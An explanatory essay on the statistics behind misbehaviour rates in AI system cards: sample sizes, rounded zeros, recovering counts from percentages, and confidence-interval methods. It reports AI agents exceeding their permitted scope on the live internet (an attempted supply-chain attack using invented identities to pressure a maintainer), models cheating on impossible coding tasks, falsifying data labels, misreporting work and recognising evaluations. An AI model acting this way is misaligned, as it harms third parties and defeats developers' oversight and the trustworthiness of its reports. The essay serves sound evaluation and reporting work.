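# Sample sizes, zero counts and missing confidence intervals in the misbehaviour rates of AI system cards

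## What a misbehaviour rate in a system card measures

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a model, describing the tests it ran on the model and their results. Some tests measure what the model can do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, for example, covers the model's abilities in automated AI research and in areas of chemistry and biology relevant to weapons. Other tests measure how the model behaves, including how often it misreported its own work, got around a restriction, sabotaged a task or acted without authorisation. Developers mostly report these behavioural results as percentages and use them to support claims about the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) relies largely on such rates to claim that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, meaning that it keeps more closely to what its developer and users intend.

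A misbehaviour rate is more like an opinion poll result than a fixed property of the model. Evaluators chose the prompts, ran them a limited number of times and decided how to classify the responses. Running the same test again would probably give a slightly different rate.

### From scenarios to a percentage

The developer begins with a set of scenarios in which the model has a chance to misbehave. It runs the model on each scenario once or many times, since a language model's output varies from one run to the next. A grader (a person, a program or another language model) decides whether the behaviour occurred in each run. The developer divides the number of runs in which it occurred by the total number of runs to get the misbehaviour rate.

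The Astra card contains one of the better documented misbehaviour rates. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its own staff had earlier given to Codex, its coding agent. For each task, it kept the existing conversation but had GPT-6 Astra write a new final turn, while a language model simulated the replies of any tools the agent called. It did the same with GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model. An automated monitor then graded the severity of each final turn from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means conduct that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking, or disabling a monitoring system. The monitor rated 34 of Astra's turns (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%) at severity 3 or above.

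A trial is one unit that the grader scores once for the behaviour. Depending on the test, this is a prompt, a response or a whole agent run. An event is a trial in which the grader recorded the behaviour. The number of trials is n, the number of events is k, and the observed rate is k divided by n. In OpenAI's simulation, one trial is one new final turn, n is 54,218, and k for Astra is 34.

The rate depends heavily on how severe a fault must be for the developer to count it. Severity 1 and 2 flags, which cover milder faults such as overstating confidence, occurred on 13.62% of Astra's tasks and 19.46% of Sol's. A developer could therefore correctly report Astra's rate as 0.06% or nearly 14% using the same tasks and grader.

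What counts as a trial also varies between tests, even within one card. OpenAI counts complete agent runs, called rollouts, when it tests whether agents accept a refusal from an automatic reviewer, but it counts single assistant messages in its simulated conversations about mental health. A conversation with one bad reply among twenty assistant messages would have a failure rate of 5% by message and 100% by conversation. Elsewhere in the card, a trial is a set of attempts. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, estimated an 8.5% chance that malicious instructions hidden in outside content would succeed against Astra at least once in 15 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 0.6%.

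### The true rate and the binomial model

If a developer runs 300 trials and the grader records 3 events, the observed rate is 1%. Readers usually want the true rate, which is the long-run share of events if the developer repeated the same test without end. The test is the same only if the model version, the instructions, the amount of reasoning the model may do, the pool of scenarios and the grader all stay fixed. Changing any of them can change the true rate. For example, when OpenAI tested its models in realistic workplace applications, 18.8% of Sol's runs ended in some misaligned outcome. The figure was 8.0% when the model could see a policy on when to ask the user for approval.

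The binomial model is the standard link between the true rate and the count. If the true rate is p, the probability of exactly k events in n trials is

P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

The bracket counts the ways of placing k events among n trials, and the remaining terms give the probability of each arrangement. With p at 1% and n at 300, the formula gives exactly 3 events in about 23% of repetitions, no events in about 5%, and 6 or more in about 8%. The same model could therefore show 0% in one round of testing and 2% in the next by chance alone. Quite different true rates could also have produced the 3 events. A true rate of 0.5% yields 3 or more events in about 19% of repetitions, and a true rate of 2% yields 3 or fewer in about 15%.

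The statistical model assumes that every trial has the same chance of an event and that the trials are independent, meaning the outcome of one doesn't change the chance in another. The first assumption can hold even if scenarios differ a lot in how likely they are to provoke misbehaviour, as long as each trial uses a scenario drawn at random from one pool, because every trial then has the same chance before the draw. Independence is harder to achieve. A developer who writes 30 scenarios and samples each of them ten times has 300 trials, but if one scenario provokes misbehaviour, several of its ten samples are likely to show it, so the 300 trials hold less information than 300 independent ones.

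### What a 95% confidence interval means

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from k and n. If the developer repeated the test many times, the counts and ranges would vary, but at least about 95% of the ranges would contain the true rate. For 3 events in 300 trials, a common method gives a range of roughly 0.2% to 2.9%.

The 95% describes how often the procedure produces a range that contains the true rate. It is not the probability that the true rate lies between 0.2% and 2.9%, because the true rate is a fixed number that this particular range either contains or misses. To put a probability on the true rate, a reader also needs a prior view of which rates were plausible before the test, and two readers with different priors will get different answers from the same 3 events. If the test is repeated, the observed rate will fall outside the range more often than one time in twenty,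 because chance affects both tests.

A count of events and trials narrows the range of plausible true rates, but that range can still be wide. Three events in 300 trials would be very unlikely if the true rate were 5% or 0.01%, but they do little to distinguish 0.5% from 2%. Over a million uses, that is the difference between 5,000 events and 20,000, assuming that real use resembles the test, which is a big assumption.

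The interval also accounts only for chance. A count of 3 in 300 gives the same interval even if the grader missed half of the real events or the scenarios are unlike anything users do.

### Ten runs or nineteen actions

These calculations require a definition of one trial. An incident from July 2026 shows how much that definition can vary. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced AI models, was running agents on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that agents must attack to solve a security challenge. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

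AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs across seven models. On 28 July the institute's security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through the anonymity network Tor. Staff stopped the evaluation and reviewed all the runs, partly with automated scans of the transcripts and partly by hand. They recorded 19 actions that went beyond the scope of the test and were directed at real people and organisations on the live internet. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to press a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

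The 19 actions occurred in 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had 43 runs, took 17 of the actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in one of its 35 runs. By subtraction, 9 of the 10 runs were Mythos 5's, and the remaining five models had 44 runs in total without any such action.

| What is counted | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one unsanctioned action, all models | 10 of 122 | 8.2% |
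| Unsanctioned actions, all models | 19 over 122 runs | 0.16 per run |
| Runs with at least one, Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 20.9% |
| Runs with at least one, GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% |
| Runs with at least one, the other five models | 0 of 44 | 0% |

The institute's technical paper, in a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog, puts the 19 instances next to the 122 attempts. Dividing 19 by 122 gives the average number of actions per run, 0.156. Expressed as 15.6%, this is not a share of runs, because one run can contain several actions and the figure could exceed 100%. For the same reason, the binomial model doesn't fit, since it allows at most one event per trial. The average may be the better figure for estimating how much cleaning up to expect. To estimate how likely a run is to go wrong, readers can use the count of 10 in 122 runs or, better, the separate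 count for the model in question, since the pooled rate of 8.2% describes none of the seven models.

Smaller units would have the opposite effect. An agent takes many steps in one run, so an evaluator who counted each step as a trial would report a far lower percentage for the same conduct. This is the main reason to choose the unit before the results come in. An evaluator who chooses it afterwards can, even unintentionally, pick the one that gives the more welcome number.

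Even with the run as the unit, these data fit the binomial model badly. The chance of an event varied between runs, because the runs used different models and because, AISI found, a faulty prompt in a number of runs had led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope. The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub, the code-sharing site, with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had set up there, and later agents found and used them. AISI describes the 19 cases as a few connected behaviours that arose primarily from one sustained line of activity by one agent. An ordinary confidence interval around 10 of 122 would therefore count some of the same evidence several times.

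### This test, tests like it, and real use

Readers often take a single percentage as the answer to three questions: how often the model misbehaves in this test, how often it would misbehave in similar tests, and how often it misbehaves in real use. A confidence interval can quantify the uncertainty in the first two answers at most.

The confidence interval gives a plausible range for the misbehaviour rate on the test that was run, as long as each run has about the same chance of misbehaviour and the runs are roughly independent. To apply it to other tests of the same kind, the developer needs scenarios that are a fair sample from a wider pool, and an interval that reflects the differences between scenarios as well as between runs.

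A later AISI test, with results in the Astra card, shows how much a rate can depend on the wording of the instructions. The institute simulated a hard security challenge in which internet access appeared to be on by accident, and looked for attacks on outside software projects. Astra carried out such attacks in 60 of 499 samples (12%) when the instructions left open whether the internet was in bounds. OpenAI reports that it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when the instructions ruled the internet out more explicitly. The interval around the 12% runs from about 9% to 15%, far above the 0.4% from an almost identical test. Another ten thousand samples with the original wording would have narrowed that interval without moving it towards 0.4%.

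The test rate is an even less direct measure of behaviour in real use, and it can be too high or too low. Developers often pick scenarios because they are hard, which tends to push the test rate above the real one. OpenAI, for example, chose the tasks in its coding deception test to draw out dishonesty, and it does not expect the rates to match those in production. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, which would push the test rate below the real one. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, a count large enough for a tight interval of roughly 0.1% to 0.3%. It also found that at the highest reasoning setting Astra remarked on being under evaluation in 50.6% of samples. Partly for that reason, and partly because it had only a few days of access, Apollo concluded that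 the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment one way or the other. More trials would not answer that objection, because it does not depend on the sample size.

Some developers try to make test rates predict real use by drawing the scenarios from real traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which describes the method behind the 54,218 Codex tasks, treats the share of misbehaviour in simulated conversations as a direct prediction of the share after release. The developer can then check that prediction by taking the same measurement on actual traffic. This is a much better basis than a set of trick questions, but it has limits. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of evaluation in 9.6% of the simulated Codex tasks, against 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models. The tasks also all came from OpenAI's own staff,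 whose work differs from that of outside customers. OpenAI therefore presents the result as a signal about risk inside the company, not as a direct measure of safety among outside customers.

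## Finding the counts behind a published percentage

Calculating a confidence interval requires the number of events and the number of trials, but system cards often print only the percentage. The counts are sometimes given elsewhere in the card or in a linked report, or a reader can work them out, at least roughly, from the percentage.

### What recent cards report

The table lists ten results for GPT-6 Astra. Nine come from OpenAI's system card, and the tenth comes from AISI, which announced the findings on 28 September and reported them in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026). A supply-chain attack inserts malicious code into software that other people rely on. A dash means that the source gives no number in its text or tables.

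| Test of GPT-6 Astra | Published result | Events | Trials | Runs per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe misconduct in simulated Codex tasks | 0.063% | 34 | 54,218 | 1 |
| Falsifying data labels (run by Apollo Research) | 0.17% | 17 | 10,000 | – |
| The same task, with the harm of false labels explained | No false labels | 0 | 20,000 | – |
| Supply-chain attacks, rules on internet use unclear (run by AISI) | 60 of 499 samples | 60 | 499 | – |
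| Getting round a refusal by an automatic reviewer | No attempts | 0 | – | – |
| Getting round a warning or access barrier | 19% | – | – | – |
| Attacking a decoy service during a hard hacking task | No attacks | 0 | – | – |
| Obeying improper instructions on a message board | 0% | 0 | – | – |
| Destructive action in workplace applications | 0.0% | – | – | – |
| Supply-chain attacks (AISI's later report) | 29% | – | – | 5 |

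Four of the ten results have both an exact count and an exact number of trials, but none of the ten has a confidence interval. Outside evaluators produced three of those four. OpenAI reports its own tests of whether Astra respects restrictions only as percentages or as statements that nothing happened.

For two deception tests, the text gives only ratios. Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as Astra, and it failed ten times as often to mention that its search tool was unavailable. The tenfold ratio could mean 50% against 5%, or ten cases against one.

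OpenAI reports zeros in several ways. It writes that Astra made no attempts to get round the automatic reviewer, which means that k is 0. A chart caption gives 0% for the message board, and the workplace table has several entries of 0.0%. If n is large, a percentage like these can be the result of rounding down a few events. The card also reports AISI's finding of "no instances" of Astra sabotaging AI safety research, but doesn't give the number of trials.

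On 9 September, six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a caution that an absence of failures does not establish reliability across settings. It explains that the decoy test covers only two planted services in unusually difficult tasks, so the zero is limited evidence about other tasks. This warning about coverage is useful, but a reader still needs the number of trials to judge how strong the zero is as evidence about behaviour on the test itself.

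OpenAI does print a 95% confidence interval beside each refusal rate in the same card's section on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusal training. It also notes that Astra's decline on hateful requests combining text and images is not statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly explain it. OpenAI's earlier card for GPT-5.5 describes most of that model's declines on disallowed content in the same way. The company could report uncertainty for the alignment tests too.

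The summaries at the front of system cards often describe results without giving numbers. In its summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports no new concerning alignment properties. Anthropic describes Claude Sonnet 5 as posing very low alignment risk, though higher than earlier Sonnet models. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the highlights of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card, which include the finding that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. "More likely" could mean a doubling or a difference of a few cases, so a reader has to find the underlying test before judging the claim.

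### Kaur's review of nine disclosures

Older documents seem to have been worse. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, looked through nine public disclosures for rates of harmful output. Only one result across all nine had an exact numerator and denominator. None of the nine gave the information about dependence between trials needed to interpret such a count.

The nine documents come from four developers:

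- OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report and GPT-4o system card
- Anthropic's cards for Claude 2, the Claude 3 family, and Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4
- Google's reports on the first Gemini models and Gemini 1.5
- Meta's papers on Llama 2 and Llama 3

Kaur does not explain the choice of documents. They are well known and come from large developers, but they are not a random sample, and some are general technical reports with a safety section. The newest dates from May 2025, more than a year before the Astra card.

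The review takes up two sentences of a preprint that is mainly about how much evidence a clean test result can provide. Kaur calls it preliminary and leaves the full audit to separate work. Kaur is the preprint's only author and is at APIsec Research Labs, the research arm of a security company. The preprint doesn't list the results Kaur examined or explain whether a count in a figure or appendix would have qualified. The one complete result is probably the Claude 2 figure of 4 in 328 prompts, since Kaur analyses it elsewhere in the preprint.

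This is weak evidence about how often developers omit counts, but the claim is easy to check against newer cards. The Astra card alone contains several exact pairs, so "only one" no longer describes the best current practice. The broader complaint still holds, because five of that card's nine results in the table above lack the number of trials. Kaur also reasonably argues that developers could mostly fix this without new measurements, since they already have the counts when they calculate the percentage.

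### Where to look for the counts

A system card can be very long. All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* puts Anthropic's card for that model at 232 pages, and the number of trials may be far from the headline percentage. It helps to search in this order:

1. Search the text for the name of the test and for the words developers use for trials, such as samples, rollouts, trajectories, prompts and runs. Note which of these the percentage counts, and at which reasoning setting.
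2. Read the figure captions and axis labels. In the Astra card, the share of runs in which Astra engaged with the message board at all (27%) appears in a caption and not in the paragraph about the test. The caption to Gray Swan's chart explains that its attack success rates are averages across behaviours.
3. Check the appendices and the change log. On 22 September, OpenAI added an appendix with Astra's results on updated versions of some alignment tests. It also corrected Astra's health scores because of a misconfigured evaluation.
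4. Look for a separate report by the outside evaluator, which may explain how it built a summary figure.
5. If there is still no total, multiply the number of scenarios by the number of runs per scenario. This gives the planned number of trials, and the actual number may be slightly lower.

A linked report can help explain the counts in a system card, but it may use a different sample, as AISI's supply-chain test shows. Souly and colleagues started with 100 scenarios and ran each one five times, for 500 planned samples. The Astra card lists 499 and 500 samples, which fits this design with one sample missing. For the later report, they separated out the 10 scenarios that had most often led Astra out of scope in early testing. They used the other 90 to measure behaviour more broadly, with five runs each, for 450 planned samples per model.

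However, Astra carried out attacks in 12% of samples in the card and 29% in the later report. Souly and colleagues had made the simulation more realistic after the earlier testing, among other changes, so a reader should not apply the report's 29% to the card's 499 samples.

The results for clearer instructions differ even more. The card gives 2 attacks in 500 samples. In the later report, Astra still took unsanctioned actions in 4 of 49 samples after AISI added a line stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Those 49 samples came only from the 10 most provocative scenarios, where Astra took unsanctioned actions in 26 of 50 samples without the line. The later report gives exact counts for these scenarios but only percentages for the broader set, which is much more representative.

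### Working backwards from a rounded percentage

If a reader can't find the counts, the percentage still limits what they could be. If a published rate of 37.5% is rounded to one decimal place, the exact share is between 37.45% and 37.55%. A reader can try each possible number of trials and check whether a whole number of events gives a share in that range. For example, 8 trials would fit, because 3 events give 37.5%, but 10 trials would not, because 3 events give 30% and 4 give 40%.

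In general, if r is the printed rate as a fraction and h is half a unit in its last printed digit, the counts must satisfy

n × (r − h) ≤ k < n × (r + h)

For 37.5%, r is 0.375 and h is 0.0005. A single rate usually fits many possible values of n. Several rates from tests with the same number of trials leave fewer possibilities, because one n has to fit them all.

*Reward Hacking*, a set of online notes on Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test in which Anthropic gave its models coding problems that they could not solve honestly and recorded how often they cheated. Mythos Preview cheated in 37.5% of cases without a special instruction and in 20.0% when the prompt discouraged cheating. The rates for the older Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%.

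The smallest number of trials that fits all four rates is 40. The counts would be 15 and 8 for Mythos Preview, and 18 and 15 for Opus 4.6. Any multiple of 40 would fit too, but with 80 trials all four counts would have to be even, which would happen by chance only about one time in 16. If there were 40 trials, the drop from 45.0% for Opus 4.6 to 37.5% for Mythos Preview is three cases.

The number of trials can also differ between conditions. In a similar test with impossible tasks on a computer's graphical interface, the rates were 13.3% and 24.0% without a special instruction, and 3.8% and 31.6% with a prompt against cheating. No number of trials below 80 fits all four rates. The smallest number that fits is 75 for the first pair and 79 for the second, so Anthropic may have had slightly different numbers of usable trials in the two conditions.

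In OpenAI's workplace table, Astra's overall rate of misaligned outcomes without the policy on when to ask for approval was 3.4%, but its rate of unauthorised transactions was 6.8%. One type of misaligned outcome can't be more common than all types combined in the same set of trials, so OpenAI must have calculated at least some of the rates from different sets, probably by counting only tasks where the outcome was possible.

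The rates within a single row can still show the smallest number of trials that fits them all. With the policy in place, the rates of service disruption for the four models were 0.6%, 0.3%, 1.0% and 0.3%. If every model had the same number of trials, there must have been at least 308. At that number, Sol's 1.0% is 3 events and Astra's 0.3% is 1. The true number could be larger, since 616 trials with twice as many events would give the same rates, but the gap between the two models may well be only a few events.

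The method also works for success rates. In the GPT-5.5 card, the four scores for handling requests for sexual content are 0.933, 0.940, 0.933 and 0.925. The smallest number of trials that fits all four is 134, which would mean 9, 8, 9 and 10 failures. If that is right, the best and worst scores differ by two responses.

### When the method fails

If the rates are simple shares of the same number of trials, the smallest number that fits them all is a lower limit on n. It is a better guess at n the less likely it is to fit by chance. With n trials, the possible rates are 100/n percentage points apart, and a rate printed to one decimal place covers a range of 0.1 points. A wrong n therefore fits any one rate with a probability of about n/1,000.

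With about 40 trials, a published rate has a 4% probability of matching a whole-number count by chance. The probability that all three different rates in Anthropic's coding test would match the same number of trials, for some number up to 40, by chance is less than one in a thousand, so 40 or a multiple of it is a strong guess. With about 300 trials, the probability rises to 30% for each rate, and chance matches become common. From 1,000 trials upwards, every number of trials fits every rate. If the developer rounds to whole percentages, this happens from 100 trials.

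AISI's supply-chain results show how a convincing guess can still be wrong. Souly and colleagues give the attack rates as 29% for Astra and 6% for Sol. The Next Web reported them as 29.2% and 6.3% in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The smallest number of trials that fits both rates is 48, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. Three in 48 is exactly 6.25%, so this fit assumes that AISI rounded halves up, which not all software does. Two unrelated rates would both fit the same number of trials, 48 or fewer, only about 4% of the time, which makes 48 look like a good answer.

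The sample size can't be 48, because 90 scenarios with five runs each give 450 planned samples for each model. A total of exactly 450 doesn't fit the published 29.2% either, because 131 events would round to 29.1% and 132 to 29.3%. But AISI had one sample missing in some of its other comparisons, and a few missing samples here would explain the percentages. For example, 131 of 449 is 29.2% and 28 of 447 is 6.3%. These counts are plausible but not established. If AISI included the 10 provocative scenarios in the total, the planned number would be 500, and 146 events would give exactly 29.2%. In any of these cases, a reader who assumed 48 samples would get a confidence interval about three times too wide.

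Working backwards from a percentage often rules out a sample size more easily than it identifies one. With 50 samples, for instance, every percentage must be a multiple of 2. On the 10 provocative scenarios, Souly and colleagues found that Astra asked for permission in 82% of runs and treated an automated reply as permission in 44%. Those rates are consistent with 41 and 22 runs out of 50. The Astra card reports that in AISI's earlier testing the model asked in 81% of cases and sometimes (27%) went ahead after only automated messages. Both percentages are odd numbers, so neither can have a denominator of 50.

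Some published percentages are averages of several rates, so they have no single pair of counts behind them. Apollo Research tested GPT-5 for covert actions, meaning deceptive conduct that a model hides from its user or developer. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports an overall deception figure that is the average of the rates in 24 environments. Averaging rates can give a very different answer from pooling the trials. If a model deceives in 1 of 10 runs in one environment and in none of 990 runs in another, the average rate is 5%, but the pooled rate is 0.1%. A reader needs the counts for every environment to calculate a confidence interval for such an average.

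Even a percentage with four decimal places can fit very different sample sizes. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking estimates that 99.9534% of the model's outputs will not violate the harassment policy. Both 1 violation in 2,146 outputs and 466 violations in a million would round to that figure. OpenAI based the estimate on the observed distribution of conversations with an earlier model. If it weighted some conversations more heavily than others, the percentage may not match any whole number of violations.

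A precise percentage is much more useful when the number of trials is known. The rate of 0.063% for Astra's severe misconduct in 54,218 Codex tasks fits only a count of 34, so a reader could have recovered the count even if OpenAI had not published it.

### What rounding can hide

One event in 300 trials is 0.33%, which rounds to 0% in a table of whole percentages. A reader who takes that 0% literally would think the behaviour never occurred in the test, even though the developer saw it once. A single confirmed case of sabotage matters because it shows that the model is capable of sabotage.

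A printed 0% means for certain that no events occurred only if there were at most 200 trials. For a printed 0.0%, the limit is 2,000 trials. With 10,000 trials, a rate printed as 0% could come from as many as 49 events, and one printed as 0.0% from as many as 4.

Rounding can also hide a difference between models. At one decimal place, Astra's 34 severe flags and Sol's 73 would both appear as 0.1%, and the halving that OpenAI highlights would disappear. In whole percentages, both models would show 0%.

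Other entries in the same table can help show whether a rate of 0.0% means no events. In the workplace tests with the approval policy, the rates for circumventing restrictions were 0.0% for Astra, 0.2% for Sol and 0.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra, a related model. If all the models had the same number of trials, the smallest range that fits these rates is 445 to 571 trials per model, with one event for Sol and two for Terra. In that range, Astra would have had no events. Astra could have had an event and still rounded to 0.0% only if OpenAI ran more than 2,000 trials, which is also consistent with the rounded rates.

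The same reasoning gives a rough minimum number of trials for two of the zeros that the card reports without one. In the automatic reviewer test, Sol exploited gaps in the reviewer's setup in 0.3% of cases. With 285 trials or fewer, a single case would round to 0.4% or more, so Sol must have had at least 286 trials. If Astra had the same number, its "no attempts" means zero in at least 286 trials. In the decoy test, OpenAI reports that Astra arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2% of cases, which requires at least about 400 trials.

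AISI's 0% for GPT-5.5 is harder to interpret because Souly and colleagues tested the model on a smaller subset of scenarios and don't give the subset's size in the text. If there were 200 samples or fewer, the 0% means GPT-5.5 never delivered a malicious payload. If there were between 201 and 400, it could have done so once.

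## Putting an interval around a rate from a few hundred trials

With the number of events k and the number of trials n, a reader can calculate a confidence interval in a spreadsheet. Several formulas exist, and at the low rates common in system cards they can disagree. For 3 events in 300 trials, an observed rate of 1%, four common methods give these 95% intervals:

| Method | Lower end | Upper end |
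|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | −0.13% | 2.13% |
| Wilson | 0.34% | 2.90% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.21% | 2.89% |
| Jeffreys (Bayesian) | 0.28% | 2.64% |

The normal approximation is the best known of the four methods and the least suitable for rare events. The other three give broadly similar intervals. All four assume independent trials.

### The normal approximation

The textbook formula, which statisticians also call the Wald interval, starts from the observed rate r = k/n:

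r ± 1.96 × √(r × (1 − r) / n)

The square root is the standard error, an estimate of how far the observed rate typically falls from the true rate by chance. For 3 events in 300 trials it is √(0.01 × 0.99 / 300), or about 0.57 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 1.13 points, so the interval runs from −0.13% to 2.13%.

The formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve. About 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre.

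A misbehaviour rate can't be negative, so the lower end of this interval is impossible. With 14 or more trials, the lower end falls below zero whenever the test finds one, two or three events. Cutting the interval off at zero would remove the negative values, but the upper end would still be too low.

The formula has two problems at low rates. Its interval is symmetrical, while the binomial distribution is lopsided near zero, because the count can't fall below 0 but can rise well above its average. The formula also estimates the standard error from the observed rate, so a test that happens to find few events gets both a low estimate and a narrow interval. For example, one event in 300 trials gives an upper end of 0.99%, which would miss a true rate of 1%.

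If k is 0, the standard error is also 0, and the interval shrinks to the single point 0%. Taken literally, this would mean that ten trials without the behaviour prove it never occurs.

### Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Jeffreys

The Wilson interval also uses the normal distribution, but it calculates the standard error differently. For each possible true rate p, it asks whether the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, using the standard error that p itself would produce. The interval contains every p that passes. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives

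[k + z²/2 ± z × √(k × (n − k)/n + z²/4)] / (n + z²), with z = 1.96

For 3 events in 300 trials, this is (4.92 ± 3.89) / 303.84, or 0.34% to 2.90%. The interval extends further above the observed rate of 1% than below it. With this method, the lower limit is never below zero, and the interval still has a positive width when k is 0.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the binomial formula without a normal approximation. Its lower end, 0.21%, is the true rate at which 3 or more events would have a 2.5% probability. Its upper end, 2.89%, is the true rate at which 3 or fewer events would have a 2.5% probability. For k events in n trials, Excel gives the lower end with BETA.INV(0.025, k, n−k+1) and the upper end with BETA.INV(0.975, k+1, n−k). If k is 0, the lower end is 0.

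A reader who only wants to know how high the true rate could plausibly be can put the whole 5% chance of error at the top of the range. The upper bound is then 2.56%, the rate at which 3 or fewer events would have a probability of 5%.

The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian and starts from the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice when little is known about the true rate in advance. This prior has the same effect as adding half an event and half a non-event to the data. After the test, the true rate follows a beta distribution with parameters k + 0.5 and n − k + 0.5, and the interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile, which here is 0.28% to 2.64%.

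Someone who accepts the prior can say there is a 95% probability that the true rate is in this range. The choice of prior makes a modest difference. A uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, gives 0.36% to 2.88% for the same data.

### How often the intervals contain the true rate

The coverage of an interval method is the share of repeated tests in which the interval contains the true rate. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage, but not all the methods above achieve it. The classic comparison, *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001), calculates coverage exactly from the binomial distribution.

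They found that the normal interval performs badly even in quite large samples, and that more trials can make it worse. With a true rate of 0.5%, its coverage rises slowly to 94.5% at 591 trials, then drops to 79.2% at 592. The drop comes from tests that find exactly one event, which happens about 15% of the time. The interval for one event just reaches 0.5% with 591 trials but falls just short of it with 592.

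Many textbooks warn that the normal interval needs a minimum number of expected events, often five. Brown and colleagues show that coverage can fall to about 87% even when that rule is met. A reader also can't check the rule properly, because the expected number of events depends on the unknown true rate.

The same kind of calculation for a test with 300 trials gives the following coverage:

| True rate | Expected events | Normal | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Jeffreys |
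|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.15 | 13.9% | 86.1% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 0.5% | 1.5 | 77.7% | 93.5% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| 1% | 3 | 79.9% | 96.7% | 98.9% | 91.8% |
| 2% | 6 | 93.2% | 94.2% | 96.4% | 96.4% |

If the true rate is 1%, the normal interval misses it in one test out of five. At a true rate of 0.05%, the interval nearly always misses, because most tests produce no events and the interval then has no width.

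Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2002), in *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions*, found that the normal interval is shorter than the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals only when the true rate is near 0 or 1. For 3 events in 300 trials, for example, it is 2.3 percentage points wide, against 2.6 for Wilson. This narrowness is no advantage, because the normal interval's coverage is worst at these rates.

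The choice between Wilson and Clopper-Pearson is closer. Wilson's coverage is very near 95% when averaged over all possible true rates. Brown and colleagues recommend Wilson or Jeffreys for samples of up to 40. They call Clopper-Pearson "wastefully conservative" because its coverage is often well above 95% and its intervals are wider than necessary. However, its coverage never falls below 95%, whatever the true rate.

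That guarantee matters more for misbehaviour rates than for most other percentages. The Wilson interval's coverage is good on average, but it can fall to about 84% when the true rate is close to zero. With 300 trials, this happens at a true rate just under 0.06%. About 16% of tests would then find at least one event, and even one event puts the whole Wilson interval just above the true rate.

These misses all occur at the lower end, so Wilson's lower limit can be higher than the true rate of a very rare behaviour. The upper limits of the two intervals are almost identical in the 3-in-300 example, and the upper limit usually matters most for a safety claim. Clopper-Pearson is probably the better default for a single low rate, because it guarantees coverage and its interval is only about 5% wider than Wilson's in this example. Wilson works well for a quick calculation by hand.

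The Jeffreys interval has a similar weakness. At a true rate of 1%, its coverage is 91.8% because the interval for no events ends at 0.83%. Brown and colleagues suggest using the Clopper-Pearson upper end when there are no events, which raises the coverage here to 96.7%.

### The debate in language-model testing

These statistical results were already old when language-model developers began to discuss error bars. Miller (2024), who works at Anthropic, wrote an early and influential guide, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. It treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. The test score is then an estimate of how the model would do on the whole pool, and it has a standard error like any other estimate.

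Miller recommends reporting the number of questions and the standard error with every score, and uses the normal interval to turn them into a range. He also covers related groups of questions and comparisons between models. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library of the same name that packages his methods so developers can easily apply them to their results.

Following Miller's advice would be a big improvement on reporting a bare percentage. His formula is reasonable for the tests he has in mind, which measure ability. His example tables show invented scores from 63% to about 92% on tests with between 164 and 9,622 questions. The normal interval does fairly well in the middle of the scale, even with small samples. For 15 events in 40 trials, the normal interval is 22% to 53% and the Wilson interval is 24% to 53%.

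Misbehaviour rates are often close to zero. Miller says the central limit theorem needs a large number of questions, but he doesn't discuss how large that number must be for rare events.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) agrees that tests should have error bars, but argues that the normal interval, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), is too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. The paper adds that such tests are becoming more common because difficult and realistic questions are expensive to write. One set of competition mathematics problems has only 15 questions, and the normal interval has zero width for any model that gets all of them right or all of them wrong.

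To measure coverage, they simulated tests with known true success rates. They drew 100 rates at random from between 0% and 100%, then generated 200 sets of results for each rate at each of four test sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. This gave 80,000 simulated tests, and they repeated the experiment five times.

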